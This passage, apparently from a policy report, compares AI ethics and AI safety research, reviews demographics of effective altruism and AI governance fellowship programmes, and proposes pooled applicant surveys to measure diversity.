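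The subjects that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study may be moving closer together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and institutes such as GovAI and RAND. The vocabularies differ a good deal. Ethics papers discuss racial disparity, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge an automated decision, while safety papers discuss catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and systems that fail on unfamiliar data. But the paper identified seven kinds of risk that both groups study, including poor benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance.

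They also used a language model to turn each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the two collections were each year. The collections grew more similar over time, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. Safety research may really have widened, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools could also be making all papers sound alike. One of the two researchers assigned all the risk categories, using only titles and abstracts, so another reader might have found a different amount of overlap.

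Ethics and safety researchers often agree about the problems in AI governance but emphasise different solutions. Both worry about a lack of international coordination. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to decide who is liable when a system causes harm, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems reliable. A bill on AI models usually needs to address both liability and reliability, so an office has a practical reason to hear from both communities.

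*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the plainest definition of AI safety, work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, covers algorithmic bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. Yet people in the field often treat these subjects as marginal or as belonging to someone else. A call for "AI safety" proposals could therefore draw few applications from people who study discrimination, even if the funder didn't exclude them.

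A narrowing of disciplines may also have causes unrelated to foundations. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reports this trend and includes governance among the kinds of research it discusses. Computer science has grown so quickly that its researchers could make up a larger share of the people studying AI's social effects even without foundation funding.

### Who belongs to effective altruism

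Critics often point to effective altruism's membership as evidence that its donors recruit from a narrow group. In the 2024 survey that Forlini cites, members were mostly white and left-leaning, 68.8 per cent were male, and the average age was 32.4. A policy field with the same profile would lack many of the people AI affects, including older workers whose jobs it may change.

But nobody knows how closely the field matches the movement. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most of his governance grants did not go to longtermists, and GovAI and Horizon publish no comparable survey of their fellows. People starting a career also tend to be young. If 30 per cent of a programme's fellows came from effective altruism and the rest were half men and half women, about 56 per cent of all the fellows would be male. If 90 per cent came from the movement, the figure would be about 67 per cent. Critics can use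 the survey to decide which imbalances to look for, but they would need data on the fellows themselves to confirm them.

### What each measure shows

| Measure | Direction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Expansion | Larger cohorts and research staffs at GovAI and Horizon |
| Number of topics | Expansion | Humanity AI's grants and Coefficient Giving's call on health and economic outcomes |
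| Share of money by topic | Probably narrowing | Spending on catastrophic risk is growing much faster than the known alternatives |
| Political views | No data | Both parties host fellows, but no programme publishes fellows' views |
| Disciplines and backgrounds | Mixed | More technologists in government, many from a few disciplines |
| Countries | No data | Programmes operate in several countries, but publish little about entrants' origins |
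| Independent funders | Slight expansion | Effective number may rise from 1.5 in 2025 to 1.9 in 2026 |

The share of money could change quickly, because the forecasts for 2026 may be wrong and the older foundations' separate AI grants are hard to add up. The share also includes technical research, so policy funding alone might be more evenly split. But the two streams would be close in size only if Coefficient Giving fell far short of its forecast or Humanity AI spent its pledge much faster.

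The lack of data on countries matters because AI rules in one country affect companies and users in others. GovAI's London fellowship and Coefficient Giving's career grants are open to people from abroad, but Humanity AI's open call is only for projects with American communities. A Kenyan lawyer might get a grant to study AI governance in Britain and still find no funded post working on Kenya's AI policy. In that case, the programme that recruited her would have a more international class of fellows, but her government would gain no expertise.

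A confidential survey of applicants' disciplines, countries and views on AI could fill most of these gaps cheaply. The programmes could then pool their results, so that nobody could identify a fellow in a small cohort, and publish how applicants, fellows and alumni differed. GovAI alone receives enough applications to show whether a narrow group of fellows results from who applies or from whom the selectors choose. The programme would need to advertise more widely in the first case and change who reads the applications in the second.
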